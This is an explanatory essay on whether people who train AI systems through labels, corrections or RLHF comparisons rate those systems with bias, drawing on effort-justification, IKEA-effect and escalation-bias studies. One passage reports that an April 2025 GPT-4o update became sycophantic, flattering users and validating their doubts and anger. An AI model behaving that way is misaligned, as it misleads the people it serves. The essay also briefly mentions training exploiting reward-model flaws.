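# Effort Justification and Ownership Bias When People Rate AI Systems They Helped Train

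## How people train AI systems with feedback and then rate them

Many AI systems change in response to people's feedback, and developers and researchers often ask the same people to rate the system afterwards. Suppose an office worker spends an hour correcting an assistant that sorts her email. She moves misfiled messages, tells the assistant which words indicate a work message, and sees it sort later batches differently. The developer then asks her to rate the assistant from 1 to 7, and she gives it a 6. A colleague who looked through the same sorted messages but corrected none gives it a 5.

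She may have given the extra point because the assistant now follows her idea of what counts as work and so serves her better than it serves him. This is a real advantage, called personal fit. But the hour of effort, or a feeling that the assistant is partly hers, could also have raised her score regardless of the outputs, and in that case her rating is inflated. Psychologists have found that people often value a thing more when they have worked for it or made it, which is a reason to suspect bias here but not proof of it. Someone who has spent an hour looking at mistakes might well have a lower opinion of the assistant than someone who hasn't, and the few direct experiments have variously found higher ratings, lower ratings and no difference. The question is whether helping to train a system biases people's judgment of it, and if so, in which direction and in which settings.

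Here, an involved rater is a person who rates a system after giving feedback that trained it, or that she believes trained it. A held-out rater gave none of the training feedback. The difference between the two depends a good deal on the kind of feedback, because one person can change a system substantially with some kinds and very little with others.

### Labels, corrections and direct edits

The email assistant is an example of interactive machine learning, in which users help build a model through an interface. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with the standard procedure, in which software builds the model and experts have little control beyond preparing the data.

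The simplest form of feedback is a label. For example, a user marks a colleague's message about baseball as personal, the program adds it to the training data and refits the model, and similar messages should then go to the personal folder. In active learning, the program chooses which examples the user labels, typically ones where the model's predictions are uncertain. Recommender systems for films or music adapt to ratings similarly. Users can also adjust the model itself. EluciDebug, a research prototype that Teso and colleagues describe, sorts email with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that weighs the words in a message. It displays the words behind each decision, and the user can raise or lower their weights.

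These methods differ in how much users can see of their own influence. Active learning usually doesn't show users how their answers changed the model, whereas users who change a word's weight can see the change on the screen. If a sense of ownership does bias ratings, visible control would probably make the bias stronger. But visible control also tends to produce a system that fits its user better, which makes the bias harder to measure. People with EluciDebug, for example, tailored the classifier to their needs more quickly.

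### Comparisons that train a language model

Chat assistants need another kind of feedback, because nobody can write down a rule that scores every good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The method it describes, known as RLHF, relies on this difference. It starts with a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions. Annotators read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score predicting which answers people will prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving the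 language model too far from its starting point limits how much the process can exploit flaws in the reward model. The result is a preference-trained model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Choices become scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, set it out as follows. If answers A and B have the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

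$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, 102 and 101 also give 73%. A reward model's scores therefore have no fixed zero, so a 6 from a reward model can't be read like a 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire.

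Developers usually repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF as a continuing process in which developers repeatedly revise the preference data and reward models. Lambert describes a smaller data contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. He also stresses that the comparisons work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training. An annotator who judges the outputs of one version therefore changes the next, and if she later rates the finished product, she is rating a later version of the model she worked on.

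### Human feedback as one signal among several

Human comparisons are now only part of the feedback used to train leading models. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. Much of the shift toward AI feedback is due to price. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while the AI equivalent costs less than a cent. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and programming, as Liu and colleagues note, but they do not directly capture helpfulness or tone, so developers still need preference data for those.

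Training recipes vary, even within one company. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, keeps RLHF as a separate stage after training on verifiable rewards, to improve instruction-following and general interaction quality. By October, the company was applying both at once. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), each sample goes to either a verifier or a reward model, depending on its task. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes combining fixed rules with two types of reward model and using answers by human experts as style anchors. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models. Lambert reports only that those companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage.

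All this reduces each annotator's influence on the model. The Tülu 3 recipe, which its developers published in full, used about a million preference pairs. An annotator who judged a thousand pairs would account for 0.1% of a set that size, and for even less of the training as a whole, which includes other stages.

Users can also customize an assistant without training the model. They can write standing instructions, choose a tone, or let the service keep a memory of earlier conversations. The software passes these settings to the model as text with each new question, and the model itself doesn't change. Yet each user is responsible for nearly all of the difference between their assistant and another user's, so customization is relevant to any bias that depends on ownership.

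### Who both trains and judges

Paid annotators are the most obvious people who might rate a model they helped train. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, so the same person could in principle do both. Each annotator contributes only a tiny share of the training, and because she works through an intermediary, she may not know which released model was trained on her choices. Ownership therefore seems a weak explanation for any bias in her ratings, and habit is perhaps a better one. Lambert lists it as an open question whether repetitive labeling changes the labeler's own preferences. If it does, an annotator could come to like the style she has spent months rewarding, and then rate the model favorably without feeling that it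 was hers.

End users give feedback too, mostly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added these ratings as a training signal. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns to judge candidate models in small user trials. The trial users appeared to like the new version. After release it proved sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. People tend to approve of agreeable answers, and this preference probably influenced both the training data and the trial results. Ownership bias is an unlikely explanation, since users could not tell whether their own clicks had shaped the version they were rating.

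Developers, by contrast, know which system is theirs and may have spent months working on it. OpenAI's staff spend time with each new model before launch in sessions they informally call "vibe checks". In the April 2025 case, some of these testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the automated evaluations and feedback from trial users were favorable. These testers judged the model more harshly than the trial users did, though a single episode proves little about developers in general.

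Participants in academic studies are the only group whose contribution an experimenter can set freely, even to zero. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review three rounds of 30 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some participants marked each result right or wrong. Others also deleted bad boxes and drew the missing ones. The researchers told part of each group that the system would update on their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the supposed update. Everyone actually saw the same hand-made outputs, which were correct 80% of the time in every round. A sham update like this involves raters without letting them change the system, so its outputs cannot have come to suit them better.

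People who give feedback become involved raters only if they later judge a model trained on it. The 1,500 people who gave feedback for PRISM, a public preference dataset that Liu and colleagues use as their running example, were responding to answers from 21 existing language models. They would have to come back and judge a model trained on their feedback to become involved raters.

### What the ratings measure

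Studies of involved raters ask for quite different things under the general heading of a rating.

| Measure | What the rater does | Standard for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Guesses what percentage of outputs were correct | The true percentage |
| Trust scale | Marks agreement with statements about the system | None |
| Satisfaction | Reports how pleased she is with the system or with using it | None |
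| Willingness to pay | Names the most she would pay for it | None, though a real purchase makes a careless answer costly |
| Reliance | Accepts or overrides outputs when making decisions | The correct decision, where someone knows it |
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two outputs | Usually none beyond other people's choices |

Estimated accuracy gives the clearest test of bias because it can be compared with the system's actual accuracy. In the face-detection study, the system was 80% accurate, so a participant who estimated 70% was ten points too low. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust by asking participants to rate their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. Two people can rate a statement such as "The system performs reliably" differently without either being wrong. Reliance is a behavior, and researchers often measure it as the share of decisions in which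 the user follows the system. A high share is a problem only if the user also follows the system when it is wrong.

Satisfaction and willingness to pay are harder to interpret as evidence of bias. Teso and colleagues note that more control can greatly increase satisfaction, and people may report high satisfaction because they enjoyed shaping a system, even if they judge its outputs accurately. People may also be willing to pay more because the system suits them better or because they have a larger budget.

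Evaluations of language models rely heavily on pairwise preferences. Evaluators summarize these as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's output to another's. The win rate depends on whether ties are counted. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blinded comparison between a model before and after training. By majority vote of the human annotators, the trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons and lost 8.7%, leaving about 41% as ties. Its win rate is 50.7% with ties included and 85% without them.

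In pairwise comparisons, the effect of bias depends on which answers are compared. Suppose involvement adds half a point to the Bradley-Terry score a person would give any answer from her own assistant. When she compares two answers from that assistant, the half point is added to both and cancels out. When she compares one of them with an equally good answer from a rival, and can tell which is which, the half point raises her assistant's expected win rate from 50% to 62%. Hiding the names would remove most of that advantage, but she may still prefer answers that suit her personally.

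## Effort justification and commitment to past decisions

Effort justification means valuing an outcome more because one worked or suffered for it. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger thought that people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs conflict, and that they relieve the discomfort by changing one of them.

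The office worker who spent an hour correcting her email assistant now sees that it still misfiles a fair number of messages. An hour is a lot to spend on a mediocre assistant, so these two facts conflict. She can't get the hour back, but she can more easily change her opinions, by deciding that the corrections weren't much trouble or that the assistant is better than it seems. The more tedious the work was, the harder it is to believe that it was no trouble, and the likelier she is to think better of the assistant. If she rates it 6 instead of 5 for this reason, her rating is inflated.

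The conflict arises only when the result is disappointing. If the assistant sorted every message correctly, it would be worth the hour, and she would have nothing to justify. Dissonance theory therefore predicts that people will inflate their ratings most for systems that they worked hard on and that turned out badly.

### The initiation experiments

Everyday observation can't show whether effort has this effect, because people who go to great trouble to join a club usually wanted to join it more already, and the users who spend longest correcting an assistant may well have liked it from the start. To avoid this problem, Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), randomly assigned 63 college women to three groups of 21.

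All the women believed they were joining a group that met to discuss the psychology of sex. Those in the severe group first had to pass an "embarrassment test", in which they read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels aloud to the experimenter. The mild group read five tamer words aloud, such as "prostitute" and "virgin", and the control group read nothing. Each woman then put on headphones and heard what she thought was a live discussion. It was a recording of three students talking haltingly about the sexual behavior of animals, and the experimenters had made it as dull as they could. Afterward, she rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, each from 0 to 15.

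Out of a possible 255 points, the severe group gave an average of 195.3, the mild group 171.1 and the control group 166.7. (The control group's two subtotals add up to 170.1, so one of the figures is probably a misprint, but this doesn't affect the conclusions.) The severe group's average was 24.2 points higher than the mild group's, or about 1.4 points per scale. This difference is statistically significant but imprecise. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the true difference in total points could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 45. The mild and control groups hardly differed. Aronson and Mills concluded that, to have this effect, an initiation has to be bad enough that people can't play it down.

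The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) lists several other possible explanations for the result. The explicit passages might have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. The women might have dreaded the discussion and felt relieved when it proved harmless. A dull conversation might have seemed pleasant compared with the ordeal before it. Or they might have been pleased to pass the test, since the experimenter told everyone who took it that she had passed.

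Gerard and Mathewson, in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), tried to rule out such alternatives. They replaced the sexual material with electric shocks, which were weak for half the participants and strong for the other half, most of whom called them extremely unpleasant. They led some participants to think the shocks were part of a screening test for a discussion club, and others to think they were just part of a psychology experiment. The experimenters told some of those who took the screening test that they had passed and others that they had failed. Participants then heard a worthless recorded discussion, this time about cheating in college.

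Strong shocks led to higher ratings of both the discussion and the speakers among participants who expected to join the club, but not among those who thought they were only in an experiment. Relief or contrast can't easily explain this difference, because both groups had been through the same shocks and should have found the recording equally welcome afterwards. Pleasure at passing doesn't explain it either, since participants told they had passed gave lower ratings than those told they had failed.

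These results are good evidence that suffering for something can raise people's opinion of it, but weaker evidence that work does. Marking a few hundred emails is not much like getting shocks or being embarrassed in public. It is perhaps closer to the mild initiation, which had no detectable effect. Research on real initiations has also found evidence against the hypothesis.

### Other explanations for the effect

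Even where effort does raise ratings, dissonance may not be the reason. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, proposed in the 1960s, holds that people often work out their own attitudes by looking at their behavior, much as an outsider would. On this account, the office worker notices that she spent an hour on the assistant and concludes, without feeling any discomfort, that she must think it worthwhile. Gerard and Mathewson's experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, since a woman who had accepted painful shocks to get into a club could also have inferred that she wanted to belong to it. Later research suggests that people rely on such inferences mainly when they don't already have a firm opinion. Many users probably don't have one when a developer first asks them for a score from 1 to 7.

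Zentall offers another explanation, contrast, in which a reward seems better when it follows something worse. Clement, Zentall and colleagues (2000) had pigeons peck a key once on some trials and 20 times on others. Each requirement led to its own pair of colors, and pecking the correct color in the pair brought food. When the pigeons later had to choose between the two correct colors, they tended to prefer the one that had followed 20 pecks, although both had brought the same food. Few people would say that a pigeon is justifying its past decisions. Zentall and two colleagues later found the same preference in children.

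If contrast also explains the human results, the effect requires only that the work be unpleasant and that the outcome follow soon after. People need not have chosen the work or care whether it was worth it. But contrast does not easily explain Gerard and Mathewson's finding that shocks raised ratings only among prospective members. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007) also failed to reproduce the pigeon result, which makes it less secure.

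People may also have learned to associate effort with reward. Children learn early that adults praise hard work, and the psychologist Robert Eisenberger argued that effort itself becomes somewhat rewarding when rewards keep following it. People may also expect hard work to produce good results. This is often a reasonable guess, since an assistant corrected for an hour should usually perform better than one corrected for a minute. A rater who relies on this expectation should drop it once she sees a count of the assistant's errors, whereas a rater who wants to justify an hour of work has a motive to explain the errors away.

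Knowing which of these explanations is right would help predict who is likely to give inflated ratings. Dissonance theory, at least in its usual form, requires that people chose the work freely and weren't fully compensated for it, but contrast requires neither condition.

### The 2024 replication

Recent evidence casts doubt on the requirement of free choice. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the method that psychologists have used most to study dissonance, in which researchers get people to argue against their own opinion and then check whether the opinion has changed. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them.

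In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. The experimenter reminded some of them that they were free to refuse and had them sign a form saying so, but simply told others to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies the university might look into. According to the theory, students who had freely argued for higher fees should have come to favor them most, because they couldn't attribute their behavior to orders.

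In the experiment by Vaidis and colleagues, students who had a choice about arguing for higher fees ended up with practically the same opinion as students who had none. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04, so any effect of choice in this experiment must have been tiny. The 1983 experiment they took as their model had reported a difference of 2.40 standard deviations, from groups of ten. With or without a choice, students who argued for higher fees became more favorable to them than students who wrote about something else. Between the two free-choice groups, that difference was 0.26 standard deviations.

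This could support Festinger's original idea, which was about inconsistency and gave choice a smaller role. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as dissonance theory predicts and self-perception theory does not. But the discomfort doesn't seem to have caused the change of opinion, because among students who had freely argued for higher fees, those who felt most uncomfortable favored the increase least. Students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, a possibility Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out.

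Defenders of the theory objected that students in the low-choice group still felt fairly free, perhaps free enough to produce dissonance. On a scale from 1 to 9, these students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44, against 6.50 in the group that argued for higher fees by choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups and still claimed support for the theory. The objection has some force, since the experiment had no group without any choice. But if choice matters as much as the theory's defenders had long maintained, a two-point difference in perceived freedom should have had some effect on opinions.

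Sleegers and colleagues say they did not set out to disprove dissonance theory and tested only one of its methods. The students in their experiment did not suffer or work hard. They wrote for five minutes at most, and they weren't judging something they had worked to obtain. The replication therefore provides no direct evidence for or against effort justification.

The small samples in older experiments are a reason to trust their results less. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier experiments of the same type and found a median of 13.5 participants per group. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, about 0.43 standard deviations. Aronson and Mills had 21 per group. With groups of that size, studies of a typical effect would find a significant result only a little more than a quarter of the time, and those that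 did would exaggerate the effect. Effort justification may well be real but much smaller than the initiation experiments suggest.

### The effort heuristic and sunk cost

People also use effort as a clue to quality when someone else did the work, a tendency called the effort heuristic. Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) showed people a poem and told them that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 hours liked the poem better and thought it was worth more money. In a second experiment, people tended to prefer whichever of two paintings had supposedly taken 26 hours rather than 4, and self-described art experts were no less susceptible. In a third experiment, which used photographs of medieval armor, the number of hours had more influence when the photograph was blurred, which made quality harder to see. Ziano and colleagues repeated the poem and painting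 experiments in 2023, with mixed results.

None of these raters had any effort of their own to justify. The difference between the effort heuristic and effort justification matters for AI systems because held-out raters, who did none of the work, can apply the heuristic too. They may rate a model higher if they hear that annotators spent thousands of hours on it. If only the involved raters know about those hours, the heuristic could raise their ratings and look exactly like effort justification. An experimenter could separate the two by telling both groups how many hours went into the model.

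A person commits the sunk cost fallacy when she sticks with something because of what she has already put into it, although another option would serve her better from now on. The office worker might keep her assistant for this reason while admitting that a rival product is better. Her rating would then be accurate, and her only mistake would be keeping the assistant. Effort justification, by contrast, would make her rating wrong, even if she never had to decide whether to keep using the assistant.

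Sticking with a past investment isn't always a mistake. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many supposed cases of the sunk cost fallacy are not fallacies, and that a tendency to persist may help individuals learn. Users of a trainable assistant also have a simpler reason to persist. They would have to correct a new assistant from scratch, so staying may take less work even when the new one is better at the start. How long people keep using a system they trained is therefore poor evidence of how highly they think of it.

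### Supervisors who rate people they helped to hire

Users also decide what an assistant should learn, and developers decide which version to release. When people later judge the results of their own decisions, they may lean toward judgments that make those decisions look right. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, or escalation bias when it appears in ratings, and some of the best evidence comes from personnel management.

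Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) had people play the vice president of a retail company. Some chose one of three candidates for promotion to store manager, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then saw the same figures, which suggested that the new manager was doing badly. Those who had chosen the manager recommended larger raises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits than those who had not.

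Schoorman (1988) tested the idea in a large public-sector organization, where supervisors were rating their actual employees. According to *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015), supervisors who had taken part in hiring an employee and agreed with the decision gave higher ratings than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed, and then had to manage the person anyway, gave lower ratings than the uninvolved supervisors, though this effect was weaker.

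This study is the closest human parallel to judging a system one helped to shape, because the supervisor had a say in who got the job, worked with the person afterwards and then filled in a rating form. It also shows that involvement can lower a rating. Someone who argued against buying an AI assistant, or whose training advice was not followed, has a motive to find fault with it, just as a supporter has a motive to rate it well.

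But Schoorman's supervisors may have been right. A supervisor who interviews applicants learns things about them that an absent colleague doesn't, so the people she backed may have deserved their high ratings and those she opposed their low ones. Supervisors may also have given better assignments and more help to the people they had backed, who then performed better. Schoorman had no independent measure of performance to distinguish these possibilities from bias. Judging how well an AI system fits its user raises much the same difficulty, since the user who trained it knows things about her own needs that a held-out rater doesn't.

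Laboratory experiments can control for private knowledge by assigning the earlier opinion. In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias* (2020), Kramer and Maas had participants play managers and evaluate an employee from a performance report. The experimenters assigned each manager a past recommendation for or against the employee's promotion, so it couldn't reflect anything the participant had noticed about the employee. Managers still gave higher ratings to employees they had supposedly recommended. Kramer and Maas also tracked participants' eye movements and point to selective attention as a cause. However, participants who are told they recommended someone may assume they had good reasons, which could also explain the higher ratings.

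Angelovski and colleagues used a different safeguard. In their experiment, each manager picked one of several applicants after the applicants had filled in a personality questionnaire. The manager then had three employees: the one picked, one passed over and one who had worked for the manager from the start. Each employee read a two-page business case and answered two questions about it in writing. The manager and three outside experts graded the answers. The managers' grades departed from the experts', in favor of the people they had picked or against the ones they had passed over. This happened in all four versions of the experiment, including one that paid managers for accuracy. Skill at spotting talent would not explain the gap, because the experts would then have graded the chosen employees higher too.

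Private knowledge of how good the answers were can't explain that. A manager may have let the questionnaire influence how he read an ambiguous answer, but that would still be a grading error. So the bias in Schoorman's field study was probably real, even if some of the difference he found was deserved.

Dissonance doesn't easily explain another of the experiment's results. In three of the four versions, the manager's other employees also graded their coworkers, and they favored the one he had picked even though they had no part in the decision. They may have been conforming, or they may have taken his choice as a sign of quality. So a held-out rater in an AI evaluation isn't necessarily neutral. If she knows which assistant her colleague trained or recommended, she could pick up his bias, and comparing her ratings with his would then understate it.

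### Paid, dull and compulsory feedback work

In the initiation experiments, the volunteers' only reward for suffering was admission to a group. Most people who give feedback to AI systems are in quite different circumstances, and dissonance theory makes fairly definite predictions about them.

Pay should reduce the bias, because it gives people a reason for having done the work. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, whereas the students paid $1 had to find another reason and decided that the tasks hadn't been so bad. By the same logic, a badly paid annotator who felt free to turn the job down might need to believe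 that the model is good, while a well-paid one would not. The replication by Vaidis and colleagues varied choice but not pay, so it did not test this prediction.

*What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (Kamau, 2013) is the closest test of pay combined with an initiation. It put 70 people through a mild or severe initiation and gave about half of them a reward just for completing it. The effect of severity depended on whether people had received the reward, which fits the idea that payment matters. The British Psychological Society counts the study as a failed replication of the earlier experiments and objects that its initiation, a series of subtraction problems, was nothing like a real one. That objection is fair for hazing, but data labeling is much more like solving subtraction problems than receiving electric shocks. If subtraction problems don't produce the effect, labeling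 may not either.

Tedious work should inflate ratings more, the opposite of the effect of pay, because it leaves more to justify. The theory also implies that effort must pass some threshold before it inflates ratings. Aronson and Mills found no effect of a mild initiation, and ten minutes of clicking on answers is also mild. A person can dismiss it as no trouble and rate the system as she finds it. Many experiments on AI feedback involve only modest work, so finding no inflation in one of them wouldn't tell us much about people who have spent months on a system.

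Predictions about compulsory work are the least certain. In the usual version of the theory, an employee whose manager orders her to correct an assistant has no dissonance to resolve, because she didn't choose to do it. Zhang and colleagues (2011) found that effort raised the value people placed on a goal when they saw it as their own choice, but lowered it when they felt that someone had imposed it on them. On that evidence, an employee who has to spend a week on corrections should like the assistant less than one who has to spend an hour. Yet in the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, reducing the students' freedom made no difference to their opinions. If choice matters that little, people who are made to train an assistant should be about as biased as those who volunteer.

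Under dissonance theory, ratings should be most inflated among people who took on long, tedious work without pay and got a mediocre system out of it, such as a hobbyist who spends his weekends training a personal AI assistant. Developers are a less clear case because they have usually chosen their work but also draw a salary for it. If dissonance raises the hobbyist's rating, paying him properly for his weekends should lower it, even though the assistant's outputs stay the same.

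## Valuing what one has made or owns

The women in the initiation experiments suffered to join a group that other people had formed. A hobbyist who spends his weekends training an assistant is also making something. People often seem to value a thing more because they made it than they would value an equivalent thing made by someone else, even when the work was easy or fun. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this tendency after the Swedish retailer whose customers assemble their own furniture.

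They tested it with standard products and fixed instructions, so that nobody could adapt a product to her own taste. Because a trained assistant nearly always suits its trainer to some extent, these experiments are useful for showing how making something can affect how much people value it when personal fit plays no part.

### Boxes, origami and Lego sets

In the first experiment, 52 students received $5 each. Some assembled a plain black IKEA storage box, while others inspected a ready-made one. Each student then bid for the box, and the experimenters drew a random price. Students who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the box was worth to them. A student who valued it at 80 cents but bid 50 would fail to get the box if the price turned out to be 60. Builders bid an average of 78 cents, 63% more than the non-builders'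 average of 48 cents.

That percentage comes from a gap of 30 cents, but based on the published test statistic, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 58 cents. The builders rated their liking for their boxes at 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is below the midpoint but well above the non-builders' 2.50.

In the second experiment, volunteers in a student center followed instructions to fold an origami crane or frog. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own work. Other people, who didn't know who had folded these pieces, bid 5 cents for them, and a third group bid 27 cents for pieces by two experienced folders. The beginners valued their own attempts almost as highly as others valued expert work.

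People can be fond of something they made and still know that it isn't very good. To check for this, Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them and guess what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid 19 cents and guessed 21. If other students would really have bid closer to the 5 cents of the main experiment, the makers were misjudging the cranes' general appeal, not just expressing affection, though 14 students are very few to support that conclusion. Such misjudgment is more worrying than affection for AI evaluation, because developers usually want to know how good a system is for people in general.

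The third experiment used Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. The 118 participants worked in pairs, and each partner had a different set. Some pairs received their sets already built, some built them, and some built them and then took them apart. Everyone made sealed bids on both sets, and the higher bidder paid the amount they had bid. Builders bid 84 cents for their own set and 42 cents for their partner's. Those who had taken their sets apart bid 43 and 29 cents, and those who had received ready-made sets bid 32 and 26 cents. Only the builders' preference for their own set was statistically significant.

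Builders also offered more for their partner's set than people with ready-made sets did (42 cents against 26). Perhaps building put them in a good mood or made Lego in general more appealing. Training an assistant could similarly raise the ratings a person gives any assistant on a 1-to-7 scale, including one she had never used. This effect would cancel out when she compared two assistants directly.

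### Whether the work has to succeed

In their last experiment, Norton and colleagues had 39 people work on a storage box and told some to stop before the final two steps. Those who finished bid $1.46. Those who had to stop bid $0.59, even though they had all the pieces and could easily have completed the box at home. Norton and colleagues concluded from this and the Lego result that labor raises value only when it succeeds. They think people need to feel effective, and that a finished object is evidence that they are.

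If people inflate their ratings to justify their effort, as dissonance theory holds, the bias should be largest when the result is disappointing, whereas if they are enjoying their own competence, it should be largest when the result is good. Norton and colleagues note that every woman in Aronson and Mills's experiment got into the group, so the experiment could not show what happens when effort fails.

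An independent experiment supports only part of the completion condition. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017; also a chapter of Barth's 2019 *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*) gave 103 German students €5 each and introduced them to a supposed start-up that planned to sell bracelets woven from small rubber bands. One group picked a ready-made bracelet and wrote an essay about it. A second group spent about 20 minutes making one from a kit. Three other groups worked with the kit too, but heard that the company might produce the best designs. The first of these finished the bracelet, an assistant interrupted the second halfway through, and the third had to take the finished bracelet apart.

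The essay writers bid €0.29 and the ordinary makers bid €1.65, so the basic effect appeared again and was much larger than with the storage boxes. The table compares the other three groups' bids with the results of Norton and colleagues.

| Product | Ready-made | Finished | Left unfinished | Finished, then taken apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box, last experiment | not tested | $1.46 | $0.59 | not tested |
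| Lego set | $0.32 | $0.84 | not tested | $0.43 |
| Bracelet, with a chance of production | €0.29 (essay writers) | €2.06 | €1.53 | €0.66 |

Taking the object apart removed most of the extra value in both experiments that tested this. But the interrupted bracelet makers bid far more than the essay writers and not significantly less than those who had finished. Half the work was plainly enough to raise the bids, though with only about 20 people in each group, finishing could still add a good deal. The experiment with the unfinished boxes had no group with ready-made boxes, so we can't conclude from it that unfinished work adds nothing. The safest reading is that people need to still have some product of their work when they judge it, whether or not they have completed every step.

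It is hard to say when a model is complete, because developers keep revising it. An annotator finishes a batch of comparisons every week, but she later rates the model rather than the batch. The company sees the release of a new version as completion, while a user who has been correcting the old version may experience it as an interruption. If the effect depends on feeling effective, what matters is probably the moment a person first sees the system do what she taught it. The office worker reaches this point when the system files a message about baseball in the personal folder without her help. Most annotators never reach it, because they don't see what the model learned from their choices.

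On this account, a person who corrects a system and sees no improvement has no reason to overrate it, because her work did not succeed. This could happen in experiments that use a sham update, which leaves the system unchanged. An update that erases a user's corrections would be more like taking the Lego set apart, except that someone else does it. If the parallel holds, the user's rating should fall after such an update even if the new version is just as accurate. No experiment in this literature has tested this prediction.

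### Children who built toys alone and in pairs

Adults in these experiments might guess what the researchers hope to find, but young children are less likely to. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, had children at a science museum build foam monsters by sticking on eyes and other pieces. The children rated monsters before and after building, using a scale of five faces from very unhappy to very happy. Among five- and six-year-olds, ratings of the monster they had built rose by 0.82 points, compared with 0.36 for an identical one the experimenter had built. Three- and four-year-olds showed no clear difference.

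Handling or studying a toy did not have the same effect. When the older children used a monster as a counter in a board game, its rating rose by 0.28 points and its twin's rose by 0.21. Another group of the same age completed a drawing of a monster and afterwards liked that monster no better than its twin. These results make it less likely that attention or familiarity explains the IKEA effect.

In further experiments, children divided ten toy coins between pairs of objects to show what each was worth. Those who attached ten pieces to a monster did not value it more than those who attached five. This is weak evidence against effort justification, because building a monster took less than a minute and a half and the children enjoyed it, so even those who attached ten pieces had little effort to justify.

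Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, asked whether sharing the work weakens the effect. They tested 128 children aged five and six, half from Bristol, England, and half from Pune, India. The children sat in pairs and either built a monster each or received half the pieces each and built one together. The value they gave the monster they had built rose by 1.06 coins out of ten, while the value they gave an identical one fell by 0.27.

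The researchers had expected British children to care less about a monster they had built jointly, since British culture puts more weight on independence. They found no sign of this, and no significant difference between working alone and working together in either country. When the children had to pick a favorite monster, 66% of those who had worked alone chose their own, as did 61% of those who had worked in pairs. Sharing the work clearly didn't eliminate the effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out some weakening.

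This matters for annotators, who each supply a tiny share of the feedback that trains a large model. Norton and colleagues suggested that joint projects such as the Linux operating system might spread ownership so widely that labor hardly affects how much any one contributor likes the product. The result from Bristol and Pune goes against this for groups of two. But each child supplied half the pieces, sat next to the other builder and saw the monster finished, and the experimenter then pointed to it as "the one you built". An annotator may supply a thousandth of the comparisons, never meet the other annotators and never learn which product they helped train. The effect should be negligible for annotators if it depends on the size of a person's share, but it might persist among thousands of contributors if it depends on being able to say "I helped make this", provided they know that they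 helped.

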